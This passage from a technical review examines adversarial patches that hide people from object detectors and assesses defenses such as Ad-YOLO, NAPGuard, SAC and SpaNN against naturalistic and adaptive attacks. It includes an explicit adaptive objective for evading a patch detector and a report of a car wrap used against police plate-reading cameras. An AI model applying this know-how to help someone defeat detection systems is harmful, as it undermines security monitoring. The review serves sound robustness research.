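Ad-YOLO helps nearly as much against T-SEA and TC-EGA as against the 2019 attack that supplied its training patches, so it has learned to recognize more than the output of one method. But it provides almost no protection against the two kinds of dog patch.

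The difference is partly due to naturalistic patches doing less damage, which leaves less to repair. Measured against the detectors' average of about 93% on unpatched images, Ad-YOLO's masks recover roughly 40% of the loss caused by the 2019 patch, 10% of the loss caused by GNAP and 4% of the loss caused by DM-NAP. These shares are rough because the undefended figures in this comparison are all higher than the 30.74% average in the benchmark's main results. But the gap is too wide to be explained by the smaller damage, and the overlap scores fall just as steeply, so Ad-YOLO is missing most of the naturalistic patches.

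Even with Ad-YOLO's masks in place, the 2019 patch hides people better than either naturalistic patch, with a person AP of 57% compared with 72% and 75%. An attacker therefore doesn't necessarily gain by switching to the dog patch. It is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid a patch alarm or attention from passers-by.

### Fine detail or unfamiliar data?

NAPGuard is based on the theory that naturalistic patches evade detection because of their fine detail, but a frequency comparison by Zheng and colleagues didn't support this. They attribute the problem to the data distribution instead, arguing that a network learns the region of possible images where its training patches lie, and that naturalistic patches lie outside that region.

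To support this they measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between kinds of patch. It describes each set of images by the features that a pretrained network extracts from them, and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A small distance means that the two sets look alike to the network. The supplement by Zheng and colleagues gives distances for patches computed against three detectors. Measured from the 2019 patch, the kind Ad-YOLO trained on, they are:

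| Compared with | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR | YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 57 | 61 | 63 |
| TC-EGA | 68 | 77 | 142 |
| GNAP | 149 | 120 | 97 |
| DM-NAP | 152 | 108 | 196 |
| Clean images | 91 | 102 | 101 |

On the first two detectors, the attacks that Ad-YOLO handles well are close to the 2019 patch, and the naturalistic ones are far from it. An exception on YOLOv2 supports Zheng and colleagues' case. TC-EGA's patch isn't naturalistic, but on YOLOv2 it is unusually far from the 2019 patch, and they report that it evaded both Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard. With NAPGuard's masks, YOLOv2's person AP was 47.48% against this patch and 68.44% against the 2019 patch.

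GNAP's patch for YOLOv2, in the same column, fits less well. It is slightly closer to the 2019 patch than clean images are, so by distance alone Ad-YOLO should detect it more easily than TC-EGA's patch. Testing that would be a good check on the theory. The evidence against fine detail also has a gap, because a frequency histogram records how much fine detail an image has but not how it is arranged, so two patches could have the same histogram and still differ in a way a network can use.

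### Retraining on more kinds of patch

If unfamiliar data is the problem, more varied training patches should help. Retraining Ad-YOLO on APDE did improve its masks against GNAP and DM-NAP, but the training data then included both kinds of patch. Zheng and colleagues used 60% of the images for training and the rest for testing, and don't specify whether any patch appeared in both sets. Ad-YOLO may therefore have been tested on the same patches it was trained on, worn by different people.

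They did keep two attacks out of training altogether. AdvCloak and AdvTshirt compute patches for clothing and simulate how the fabric bends, although in the benchmark they are pasted onto people like any other patch. Zheng and colleagues compared several training sets on them, including APRICOT's printed appearing patches and GAP, the set on which NAPGuard originally trained. Person AP after masking was:

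| Training data | Ad-YOLO: cloak / T-shirt (%) | SAC: cloak / T-shirt (%) | NAPGuard: cloak / T-shirt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.29 / 8.19 | 4.17 / 34.27 | 52.21 / 50.21 |
| APRICOT | 14.43 / 17.31 | – | 43.85 / 41.27 |
| GAP | 21.04 / 29.83 | 63.19 / 45.06 | – |
| APDE | 22.36 / 37.53 | 71.29 / 64.47 | 73.16 / 70.89 |

APDE, the most varied set, gave the best result in every column. SAC's result on cloaks rose from 4% to 71%, even though its training data contained no cloaks. A network can evidently learn to recognize a new kind of patch if it trains on enough other kinds. APRICOT's patches lowered several results, although its noise control had suggested that a detector needs little more than bright, busy shapes. These patches appear mostly by themselves in public places, so a network may learn little from them about patches on people.

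Ad-YOLO gained least on cloaks, reaching only 22% with the same APDE training data, about 50 points behind SAC and NAPGuard. The variety of the training patches therefore can't fully explain the results. Unusual outlines don't explain Ad-YOLO's low score either, because the cloak patch is a plain rectangle, and Ad-YOLO's masks left person AP at 61% for circular patches and 69% for dog-shaped ones. A more likely cause is that Zheng and colleagues computed the cloak and T-shirt patches against YOLOv2 or YOLOv3. A pattern that suppresses boxes in YOLOv2 may also suppress the "patch" box in Ad-YOLO, which is closely related. SAC and NAPGuard use other networks, which the pattern wasn't designed to fool.

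Zheng and colleagues report that retraining produced an average gain of 15.09 points across the three defenses and seven attacks. SAC's 67-point gain on cloaks raises that average, and more than half of the 21 gains were under eight points.

### Known and unknown attacks on SAC

The sharpest drop on new attacks comes from Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*. They retrained SAC on patches from the 2019 attack and TC-EGA, then tested whether it could tell attacked images from ordinary ones. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

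$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

SAC scored 0.828 on combinations of attack and detector classed as known, and 0.037 on unknown ones. It raised very few false alarms, so the drop comes almost entirely from missed attacks. It found about 71% of the attacked images in the known combinations and about 2% in the unknown ones.

SAC also did poorly on some of the known attacks. It scored 0.952 on patches from the 2019 attack pasted into photographs to fool YOLOv2, but found none in 280 photographs of printed ones. When Feng and colleagues used the 2019 attack to compute a separate patch for each of 100 images, SAC scored 0.347. SAC was trained on many patches from that attack, so a new optimization run can be enough to produce patches it doesn't recognize. Ad-YOLO's 40 held-out patches may not test for this.

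Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival defense and did the retraining themselves, so their results should be read with some caution. But the results on APDE are similar. The overlap between SAC's masks and the patches in that dataset was 0.07% for GNAP and 1.32% for DM-NAP. SAC's recovery after retraining on APDE suggests that narrow training data caused most of the failure.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, isolated the effect of familiarity in a simpler task, where classifiers decide whether an image contains a patch without drawing a box around it. They trained each classifier on clean images and images with one particular patch, then tested it on that patch or on nine others. The best system for the familiar patch was 99.3% accurate on COCO photographs, while the best one for new patches averaged 79.9%.

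Training on a single patch is an extreme case, and a defender would use more. But all ten patches came from the same published collection and were optimized against the same three image classifiers, so the nine unseen patches were not very different from the training patch. Accuracy also depended on which patch was used for training, with averages on the other nine ranging from 73% to 86%. Standard ways of varying the training images, such as changing their colors or cutting pieces out, made little difference.

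The systems that did best on familiar patches did not do best on new ones. Kumar and Agarwal got their 99.3% by combining features from VGG16, a convolutional network, with AdaBoost, a classification method. But AdaBoost was among the methods whose scores fell most on new patches, where features from a vision transformer and a simple linear classifier did better. A developer who picks a patch detector by its score on familiar patches could therefore pick the wrong one. Kumar and Agarwal warn that such scores give "a false sense of security".

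### A familiar pattern in a new scene

A patch detector can also fail because the scene is new. NAPGuard's patch AP was near-perfect on Inria but only about half as high on four other datasets, all of driving images, even though the style of patch stayed the same. The high Inria score is unsurprising, because the attack in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* builds on T-SEA, which supplied most of NAPGuard's training patches.

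The difference was the size of the patch in the image. Inria photographs average about 630 by 650 pixels and show people fairly close up, while the driving images are up to 1,920 pixels wide and show small pedestrians. Averaged over stricter IoU levels, NAPGuard's AP fell from 76.64% to between 14% and 21%, as one would expect when the predicted boxes are too small for the patch. Fixing this would take training images with small, distant patches, and perhaps a network that processes the image at higher resolution, rather than more kinds of pattern in the training set.

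### Looking for the effect of a patch

A defense can avoid much of this problem by looking for a patch's effect on the detector. Feng and colleagues noticed that when a patch hides a person, the detector usually still produces a box for the person but scores it below the threshold. Their program looks for such boxes, pastes a small picture of something like a zebra, called a canary, beside or inside them, and runs the detector again, raising an alarm if the detector misses the canary. They optimize the canary so that the detector finds it in ordinary images but misses it near an adversarial patch.

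A second inserted picture, the woodpecker, is optimized to counteract the patch, so a person the detector finds only after the woodpecker is inserted also triggers an alarm. With both pictures, Feng and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.947 on the unknown attacks where SAC scored 0.037, although they had prepared the pictures for each detector with a single attack. They suggest that patches that look different may disturb a detector in similar ways. However, their method raised false alarms on 5.5% of unpatched images, compared with 0.4% for SAC.

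Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, look at the detector's first layer, where a patch tends to cause a dense cluster of strong activations:

1. They add up the layer's output over all its channels, which gives one map of activity for the image.
2. They keep only the points above a threshold, and repeat this for 20 thresholds from zero to 95% of the maximum.
3. At each threshold they group neighboring points into clusters. They record the number of points, the number of clusters, and how spread out the clusters are.
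4. A small network judges from these 20 sets of measurements whether the image contains a patch.

They trained this network on patches from the 2019 attack and tested it on a naturalistic patch made with a diffusion model. The results cover only images in which the patch fooled YOLOv2, along with the clean versions of those images. SpaNN was right on 90% of them for Inria and 86% for VOC, compared with 66% and 57% for NAPGuard.

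NAPGuard's result is striking because it was designed for naturalistic patches. But the main test used only one naturalistic pattern, and the Inria percentages are consistent with a sample of only 66 successful attacks. Themis, an earlier method that also starts from first-layer activity, reached 88% on Inria, only a few images behind SpaNN. SpaNN's advantage over NAPGuard may therefore come mainly from using the detector's activations, with the multiple thresholds adding a little.

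SpaNN and the canaries detect that an image has been attacked but don't locate the patch, so an operator who wants to mask the patch still needs a method that can locate it.

### Patterns that cover a whole garment or car

A pattern that covers a whole jacket or car has no edge separating it from the wearer or vehicle, and masking it would remove the object the detector is supposed to find.

Such a pattern is hard to label for training. If every fully covered person gets a second box labeled "patch", the class partly comes to mean "person in unusual clothes", and ordinary printed clothes could be detected as patches. Another option is to label pieces of the pattern, since recognizing one piece would be enough to raise an alarm.

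Some indirect evidence supports the second option. TC-EGA is a version of AdvTexture, and Zheng and colleagues pasted its output onto people as bounded patches. Ad-YOLO's masks overlapped these patches more than they overlapped any of the other four kinds. When AdvTexture covered all the clothing in the PBCAT tests, Ad-YOLO failed almost completely. The missing edge could explain the difference, but so could the adaptive attacks and the rebuilt Ad-YOLO used in those tests. An experiment could settle this by printing one pattern both as a square and as a full garment and showing both to the same detector. Zheng and colleagues leave patterns on clothes and cars to future work.

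People are already trying such patterns outside the laboratory. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes a demonstration at the Def Con security conference in August 2026. Bill Swearingen, who runs the noRecognition project, worked with the media company Donut Media to wrap a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drive it past a Flock camera, a type police use to read license plates. The pattern is meant to stop the software from recognizing the car, which remains visible in the footage.

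Swearingen said that the test had proved the pattern effective. TechSpot gives no detection rate, number of passes or result for the same car without the wrap, and the video of the test had not yet appeared. Swearingen also claims that he has run about 31 million tests and that his patterns defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, writes more cautiously that the patterns "can hinder some surveillance algorithms". Measuring the effect would require driving the car past the camera many times with and without the wrap, at the same speed and in similar light, and counting how often the software registered a vehicle and how often it read the plate.

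None of this tested a patch class. Swearingen says his model produces new patterns every minute, much faster than a defender could collect and label photographs of wrapped cars. But the patterns all come from one model and may share a style. If they do, anyone with enough of them could paste them onto pictures of cars and train a detector to recognize that style.

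## Can an attacker who optimizes against the patch class defeat it?

Naturalistic patches were not designed to evade Ad-YOLO, but most of them did. An attacker who has the weights of a detector with a patch class can search for a pattern that both hides a person and keeps the "patch" score low.

### The adaptive objective

For a hiding attack, that search has the form

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[S_{person}\big(A(\delta,x,t)\big)+\lambda\,S_{patch}\big(A(\delta,x,t)\big)\Big]$$

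As before, $A$ pastes the patch $\delta$ onto the photograph $x$ with a random transformation $t$. $S_{person}$ is the highest "person" score among the boxes around the wearer. $S_{patch}$ is the highest "patch" score in the image, from the same detector or a separate one. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much avoiding a "patch" detection counts compared with hiding the person. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is an ordinary hiding attack. For an appearing attack, the attacker raises the "person" score instead, while still lowering the "patch" score.

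Suppose an attacker has three candidate patterns, and the detector reports anything that scores above 0.4. The scores are invented:

| Pattern | "Person" score | "Patch" score | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.75 | Person hidden, alarm |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | Person hidden, no alarm |
| C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Person found, no alarm |

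An attacker who tries only to hide the person chooses A, which hides them best but triggers the patch class. With a weight of 1, B has the lowest total and defeats both classes. With a weight of 2, C has the lowest total, and the detector finds the person. A patch class can therefore catch every attacker who ignores it but fail against one who takes it into account. A test that uses only one weight can miss this failure if the weight is badly chosen.

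A pattern like B may not exist. If every pattern strong enough to hide a person also looked like a patch to the detector, the attacker would have to settle for A or C.

In Ad-YOLO, an attacker can partly satisfy both terms at once, because a pattern that lowers objectness lowers both the "person" and "patch" scores. An appearing attack is even easier, since raising the "person" score in a box lowers the "patch" score. In YOLOv8, the attacker would have to work on the two scores more separately.

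### What Ad-YOLO's white-box test measured

Ji and colleagues computed patches against Ad-YOLO's own weights, and person AP stayed at 80.31%. But they used the 2019 attack unchanged, which targets objectness and has no term for the patch class. The test was therefore adaptive only to the extent that lowering objectness also hid the patch from the detector.

How far the attack optimized against the patch class depends on which boxes its loss covered, and the descriptions of that loss don't quite agree. Thys and colleagues define the objectness term as the maximum objectness in the image, which would include the patch's own box. But in describing their procedure, they say they measure the score of the people who are still detected. Ji and colleagues also describe the term as the probability of detecting a person. The difference hardly matters for an ordinary YOLOv2, but it matters for Ad-YOLO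 because Ji and colleagues trained it to give patches high objectness.

Suppose Ad-YOLO gives the patch's box an objectness of 0.9 and the person's box 0.7. If the attack loss takes the maximum objectness over all boxes, the optimizer first lowers the patch's score to 0.7, then has to lower both scores together. Like an adaptive attack, this would target the patch's box, but some of the optimization would go there instead of toward hiding the person. An attack aimed only at the person might therefore reduce person AP further. If the loss covers only the boxes around people, the attack doesn't directly target the patch's box, and Ad-YOLO probably still detected most of the patches.

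Thys and colleagues' definition favors the first reading. Patch AP would have helped settle which reading is correct, but Ji and colleagues reported only person AP for this test.

An evaluation should report the share of people for whom the detector misses both the person and the patch, which can't be calculated from separate figures for people and patches. If a detector misses 20 of 100 people wearing patches and 16 of the patches, about three people get neither a "person" box nor a "patch" box when the two kinds of miss are unrelated. Because an adaptive attacker tries to make the misses coincide, the number could be as high as 16.

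In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten methods for detecting manipulated images, one of which is the direct precursor of the patch class. Based on these attacks, they warn that a defense often looks much more robust than it is when the attacker optimizes the most obvious loss function.

### An "adversarial" class in image classifiers

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* describes a classifier for handwritten digits with an 11th class for attacked images. The attacks change pixels anywhere in the image, usually by small amounts, to make the classifier misread a digit, such as a 3 as an 8. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier, generated attacked images against it, and then trained a new classifier on batches of two-thirds ordinary images and one-third attacked images.

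They then attacked the new classifier itself with two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss. The classifier put over 99.7% of these images in the extra class. JSMA changes only a limited number of influential pixels. The classifier put 83.76% of the JSMA images in the extra class, and 16.22% fooled it.

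The class also didn't always extend to attacks missing from training. A model trained on JSMA images caught between 77% and 99.6% of gradient sign images, depending on the strength of the attack, but one trained on gradient sign images caught only 9.63% of JSMA images.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defense and trained it on a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label. The extra class caught 98.5% of attacks computed on an ordinary classifier, but every attack computed on the classifier with the extra class succeeded. The average change to the image grew by only 10%, from a Euclidean distance of 2.05 to 2.26. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* acknowledges in a footnote that attacks of this kind work, though they take more computation.

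The attack needed no new term for the "adversarial" class, because it already raises the output for the chosen label above the outputs for all the others. A hiding attack on a detector with a patch class doesn't have this advantage, because the person and the patch can each have their own box. An appearing attack on Ad-YOLO is closer to the classifier case, since "person" and "patch" compete inside one box.

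Moving the extra output elsewhere didn't help much either. Another of the ten methods trains a separate network to tell ordinary images from attacked ones. Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks mathematically into a single classifier with an extra class, and again every attack succeeded, with an average change of 2.31. A third method reads the classifier's inner layers, much as SpaNN does for patches. It raised the change needed by 34% on small color photographs, but the attacked photographs still looked identical to the originals. These results give little reason to think a separate patch detector is harder to fool than a shared one.

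Keeping the weights secret didn't protect the classifier. Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half, trained one protected classifier on each half, and tested attacks computed on the first classifier against the second. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as between two unprotected classifiers. Secrecy probably helps more against printed patches, since the ones in APRICOT rarely worked on detectors other than their target. But those detectors differ in design, while Carlini and Wagner's attacker trained a network of the same design as the target.

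This only partly carries over to patches. The attacker of a classifier can alter every pixel of one image but tries to change it as little as possible. A patch may have any colors, but it covers a small area and has to work on many photographs. Evasion might therefore require a compromise other than a larger change, such as a bigger patch or one that hides objects less well.

### Is noticing an attack easier than resisting it?

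Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for a broad family of attacks on classifiers, detecting an attack and classifying the input correctly despite it are almost equally hard. This casts doubt on one reason a patch class seems promising, which is that reporting a patch sounds easier than recognizing a person despite it.

The proof concerns a classifier that can reject an image instead of labeling it. Call it robust at distance $\epsilon$ for an ordinary image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or gives the correct label. Tramèr turns this into a classifier that labels every image and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

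1. Run the original classifier on the altered image $\hat x$. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

If the attacker moved the image by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within reach and the classifier accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but this does no harm. By the triangle inequality,

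$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

so $x'$ is within the range where every accepted image gets the correct label. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a slow rejecting classifier robust at $\epsilon$. Apart from computing time, the option to reject is worth a factor of two in the size of the attack.

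The search is far too slow to use in practice, but the theorem is useful for checking published results. Tramèr applied it to 14 detection methods and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One method's claimed accuracy was 75% at a distance of 2.9 on small color photographs. This implies a classifier that is 75% accurate at 1.45 without rejecting any inputs, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance. Tramèr blames such results mainly on tests that used no adaptive attacks.

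The theorem doesn't apply directly to patches, because it needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and Tramèr points out that this measure violates the inequality. For example, changing a 50 by 50 pixel square in the top left corner of a 416 by 416 image, and then another in the bottom right, covers 2,500 pixels each time, but the smallest square containing both changes is the whole image, with 173,056 pixels. The search in Tramèr's construction could therefore leave the attacker's patch in place and find an accepted image by adding a second patch elsewhere, and a defense against one patch gives no guarantee for images with two.

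Tramèr leaves patches as an open question, but the argument would work for them if distance were counted in patches instead of pixels. The distance between two images would be the smallest number of 50 by 50 squares needed to cover every pixel where they differ, which obeys the triangle inequality. The theorem also needs one label per image, which could be whether a person is present. A system that handled any two patches, by either raising an alarm or answering correctly, could then be converted into a slow system that answered correctly despite any one patch, without raising alarms.

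A claim that a patch class withstands every possible patch therefore deserves about as much suspicion as a claim to have solved robust person detection. The argument is weaker against more modest claims, because it concerns the worst pattern anyone could put into the image file. A patch class might still catch most of the patterns that an intruder can compute, print and carry.

### Adaptive attacks on patch detectors

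Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on the defenses in their benchmark. For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the defense's output to the attack's loss, as in the objective above. They conclude that adaptive attacks "can substantially bypass existing defenses", though they present the results in a chart and don't give the values in the text. Among the defenses that detect or segment patches, SAC was easy to bypass and only PAD remained largely unaffected.

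The defenses didn't all face equally strong attacks. Zheng and colleagues explain in their supplement that for five of them, including SAC and NutNet, the benchmark reuses adaptive attacks from the defenses' original papers. They couldn't trace gradients through the large segmentation network that PAD relies on, so they only constrained the patch to match its surroundings. PAD may have survived because its attacker lacked those gradients. The same doubt applies to DIFFender, whose randomness makes an attack hard to train. DIFFender was less affected than NutNet, but NutNet faced the attack that Lin and colleagues had designed for it.

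For figures, it's necessary to combine several tests. The table shows person AP for Faster R-CNN, first without the patch finder and then with it:

| Patch finder | The attack ignores it | The attack targets it |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 46.37% → 85.81% | 36.99% → 47.00% |
| Ad-YOLO | 46.37% → 72.77% | 37.3% → 39.0% |

The figures in the middle column come from Zheng and colleagues. In the last column, the NAPGuard figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the Ad-YOLO figures come from *PBCAT*. NAPGuard's benefit falls from 39 points to 10, and Ad-YOLO's from 26 points to 2. The exact sizes of these drops mean little, because the tests used different photographs and patches, and the Ad-YOLO in the last column is a rebuilt version that finds people itself instead of masking patches for another detector. But both patch finders lost most of their benefit once the attacker took them into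 account, which agrees with the benchmark's chart.

### Trading strength for stealth

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DynamicPAE*, trained a network that looks at the scene through the attacker's camera and generates a new patch for it within about 12 milliseconds. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance between attacking the detector and resembling the picture underneath. They ran NAPGuard on the results for two detectors. All figures are AP in percent:

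| Patch | YOLOv5s | NAPGuard finds the patch | YOLOv8n | NAPGuard finds the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | – | 86.4 | – |
| GAN-NAP, a naturalistic patch | 40.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 97.7 |
| T-SEA | 48.3 | 71.0 | 60.4 | 97.9 |
| *DynamicPAE*, setting 0.5 | 43.8 | 67.1 | 58.8 | 20.2 |
| *DynamicPAE*, setting 0.6 | 36.3 | 75.4 | 46.5 | 32.3 |
| *DynamicPAE*, setting 1.0 | 14.9 | 83.1 | 26.0 | 66.1 |

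Within the three *DynamicPAE* rows, stronger attacks are easier to find. Moving from 0.5 to 1.0 against YOLOv8n lowers the detector's AP by another 33 points but more than triples NAPGuard's. On YOLOv5s the same move raises NAPGuard's AP by only 16 points. Hu and colleagues take some comfort from this, since the most harmful patches are the ones a defender is most likely to notice. (Their text puts NAPGuard's AP for the strongest patches at 95.3%, which doesn't match the 83.1% in their table.)

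Against YOLOv8n, patches made at the 0.5 setting do slightly more damage than older T-SEA patches, yet NAPGuard's AP is 20.2% on the 0.5 patches and 97.9% on T-SEA. Within one method, an attacker has to trade damage for evasion, but a better method can improve both. NAPGuard's training, which used mostly T-SEA patches, partly explains the difference in AP.

These attacks weren't even fully adaptive, because Hu and colleagues aimed to make the patches resemble the original picture and never used NAPGuard's output. An attacker who used it would presumably get a better trade-off. But they would have to carry a screen to show a patch that changes with the scene, and a human guard may notice a screen sooner than a printed shirt.

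### Retraining on adaptive patches

The obvious reply is to compute patches that evade the patch class, label them "patch", and train on them:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_\delta\;L_\theta\big(A(\delta,x,t),\hat y\big)\Big]$$

The labels $\hat y$ include boxes for both the person and the patch. The inner attack raises the loss by making the detector miss either one, so it searches for much the same patterns as an attack that uses the adaptive objective.

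All 200 patches in Inria-Patch came from attacks on the four models without a patch class, so Ad-YOLO was never trained on a patch optimized to evade its "patch" label. Attacking Ad-YOLO itself and retraining it on the resulting patches might strengthen it considerably.

Results from related methods suggest that one round of retraining wouldn't be enough. Newly computed patches still worked against the retrained detectors of Bayer and colleagues and of Gittings and colleagues. SAC is the closest precedent, because Liu and colleagues trained it on new attacks throughout, and it still did badly in the benchmark. However, those attacks only had to fool SAC's U-Net, and patterns that fool both the U-Net and a person detector may be rarer.

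Zheng and colleagues got an average gain of 15 points by retraining three defenses, but they computed the patches against the object detectors without accounting for the defenses. The gain therefore doesn't show whether an attacker who optimizes against the patch class can defeat it.

*PBCAT* is the best argument for continuing anyway. It describes adversarial training as a widely recognized defense against adaptive attacks, and its own detector held up fairly well under them. But that detector has no patch label, so nobody yet knows whether a label trained the same way would hold up as well.

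### Making evasion expensive

A defender can also accept that evasion is possible and try to ensure that it weakens the patch. Zheng and colleagues found that whether this works depends on what the defense measures. When an attacker suppresses the strong network activity that Zmask detects, or the unpredictable pixel values that Jedi detects, the patch also loses much of its effect on the object detector. An attacker can evade LGS by adding a loss term that smooths out sharp pixel differences, which weakens the patch only slightly.

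A patch class might or might not withstand an attacker who optimizes against it. The noise control in the APRICOT experiment suggests that a detector can rely on bright colors and busy texture to recognize the class, and a hiding attack may not need either.

Strengthening the person detector makes adaptive attacks harder, because weak patterns no longer fool it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, NAPGuard added 10 points of person AP to an ordinary Faster R-CNN but 27 to an adversarially trained one, even though the attacks also targeted NAPGuard. This is the clearest sign so far that learning to recognize patches can help against an adaptive attacker if the person detector is already hard to fool.

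### Printing, distance and time

An adaptive pattern has to keep two scores low after printing, in changing light and at every distance. Hu and colleagues measured how much random changes in a patch's placement and appearance weaken an ordinary attack. When they optimized a separate patch for each photograph without these changes, YOLOv5s's AP fell from 79.0% to 3.4% in 128 steps. With random changes, 2,048 steps lowered it only to 27.0%, though the photographs may have differed. Their generator lowered it to 16.3% under the same changes, so a better method recovers some of the attack's lost strength.

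These conditions can also weaken the defense. In Zheng and colleagues' photographs of printed patches, the defenses did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, with AP 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. They did better in brighter light. An intruder who walks toward a camera in dim light therefore benefits from both effects. The patches were not optimized against the defenses, and a printed patch optimized against a patch class could do better or worse.

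Video helps the defender more, since detecting the patch in one frame is enough to raise an alarm. Suppose a pattern avoids the "patch" label in 95% of frames. If the frames were independent, it would avoid the label throughout a two-second, 50-frame video only about 8% of the time. Neighboring frames look alike, so the real advantage is smaller. An operator who responded to every detection would also respond to every false alarm, so operators would probably wait for several detections in a row.

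### Randomized probes

The canary and woodpecker method of Feng and colleagues tests for a patch's effect by inserting small pictures into the image. An adaptive attacker would have to hide the person and leave the inserted zebra visible:

$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,r}\big[S_{person}-\lambda\,S_{canary}\big]$$

Here $r$ stands for the defender's random choices. Feng and colleagues randomize the insertions so that an attacker can't prepare for one fixed probe, and they report that the method remained effective against attackers who knew about it.

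There is good reason to expect this on YOLOv2. The strongest hiding patches lower objectness, which suppresses a zebra as readily as a person. An attacker could lower only the "person" probability instead, but Thys and colleagues found that such patches hide far fewer people. This reasoning is weaker for YOLOv8, where an attack on the "person" score might avoid suppressing the zebra with little loss of effectiveness.

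Randomness offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can average over the defender's choices just as they average over lighting and angle. One of the ten defenses Carlini and Wagner tested was randomized. It ran a classifier repeatedly, switching off random parts each time, and rejected any image whose outputs varied too much. Their first adaptive attack failed, with the defense still catching 60% of the images. They traced the failure to a poorly scaled loss function and ultimately defeated all ten methods. Had they stopped after the first attempt, the defense would have looked fairly robust, so the canary's good results need confirming by someone trying hard to break it.

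## What does a patch class cost in labels, computing and accuracy?

A patch class that some attackers can evade may still be worth having if it needs little extra labelling and computing and barely reduces accuracy. Ji and colleagues claim that Ad-YOLO adds a negligible delay and "very little extra training cost", with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. They are right about the delay, but training requires far more extra resources than they suggest. Their tests also don't show how much of the small loss of accuracy comes from the patch class.

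### Free labels and expensive ones

Labeling pasted patches takes almost no manual work. Zheng and colleagues used a program to label all 94,000 images in APDE with a box and a mask for every patch. Drawing just the boxes by hand would take about 260 hours at ten seconds per image.

Photographs of printed patches take far more work. For APRICOT, Braunegg and colleagues printed 60 patches on stiff card and gave three to each of 20 volunteers, who photographed them in at least five public places from varied distances and angles. The volunteers produced 1,011 photographs over a summer, about 50 each. At that rate, matching the size of APDE would take about 1,860 volunteers. Each photograph also needed a box around the patch and three separate judgments of the viewing angle. The three judgments didn't all agree for about 30% of the photographs.

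Outlining the patches for APRICOT-Mask took three annotators and a manual review. Liu and colleagues then computed new boxes from the outlines and describe them as more accurate than the original ones. Hand-drawn labels are therefore slower to make and less exact than automatic ones.

Pasted patches take little work partly because they leave out much of what happens to a printed one. A pasted patch is usually flat, with nothing in front of it. In APRICOT's photographs, the card is bent about a quarter of the time and photographed at an angle of between 5 and 45 degrees about 60% of the time. A printed patch may also be partly covered by a hand or a shadow, and the printer may have changed its colors. The program can imitate some of these effects, but *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark for physical attacks on detectors, describes the loss between digital and printed patches as "often uncontrollable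 and unpredictable". It also notes that nobody can photograph two patches under identical conditions, which makes fair physical tests hard to run.

For training, the missing effects may not matter much. The joint detectors in the APRICOT study learned only from pasted patches and still found about 98% of the printed ones. Braunegg and colleagues considered it impractical to photograph enough printed patches to train a detector, and on a small budget it is sensible to save the photographs for testing. But stiff card bends less than a shirt, so a developer who expects patches on clothing should also photograph some on cloth.

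### Ad-YOLO's computing bill

Ji and colleagues report that each model took four GPUs four days to train and each attack run took one GPU one day. Inria-Patch needed three adversarially trained models and 20 attack runs, besides the baseline YOLOv2. One GPU working for one day is a GPU-day, so the bill is:

| Step | Calculation | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Train the baseline YOLOv2 | 4 × 4 | 16 |
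| Train $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ | 3 × 4 × 4 | 48 |
| Run the attacks that produce the patches | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| Train Ad-YOLO | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Total | | 100 |

The defense takes 100 GPU-days, not counting the white-box tests or any separate attack runs for the patches used to train $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$. An ordinary YOLOv2 takes 16 GPU-days, so the defense adds 84.

Ji and colleagues say Ad-YOLO takes as much computing as normal training, but this counts only the last 16 GPU-days. They argue that a developer can compute patches in parallel, whereas adversarial training has to alternate between attacking and retraining. But they also alternated between attacking and retraining to make their own patches. The five attacks on a model can run at the same time, but the attacks on $M_1$ can't begin until $M_1$ has been trained with patches computed against the baseline. Even with the attacks in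 parallel, the whole sequence takes 24 days.

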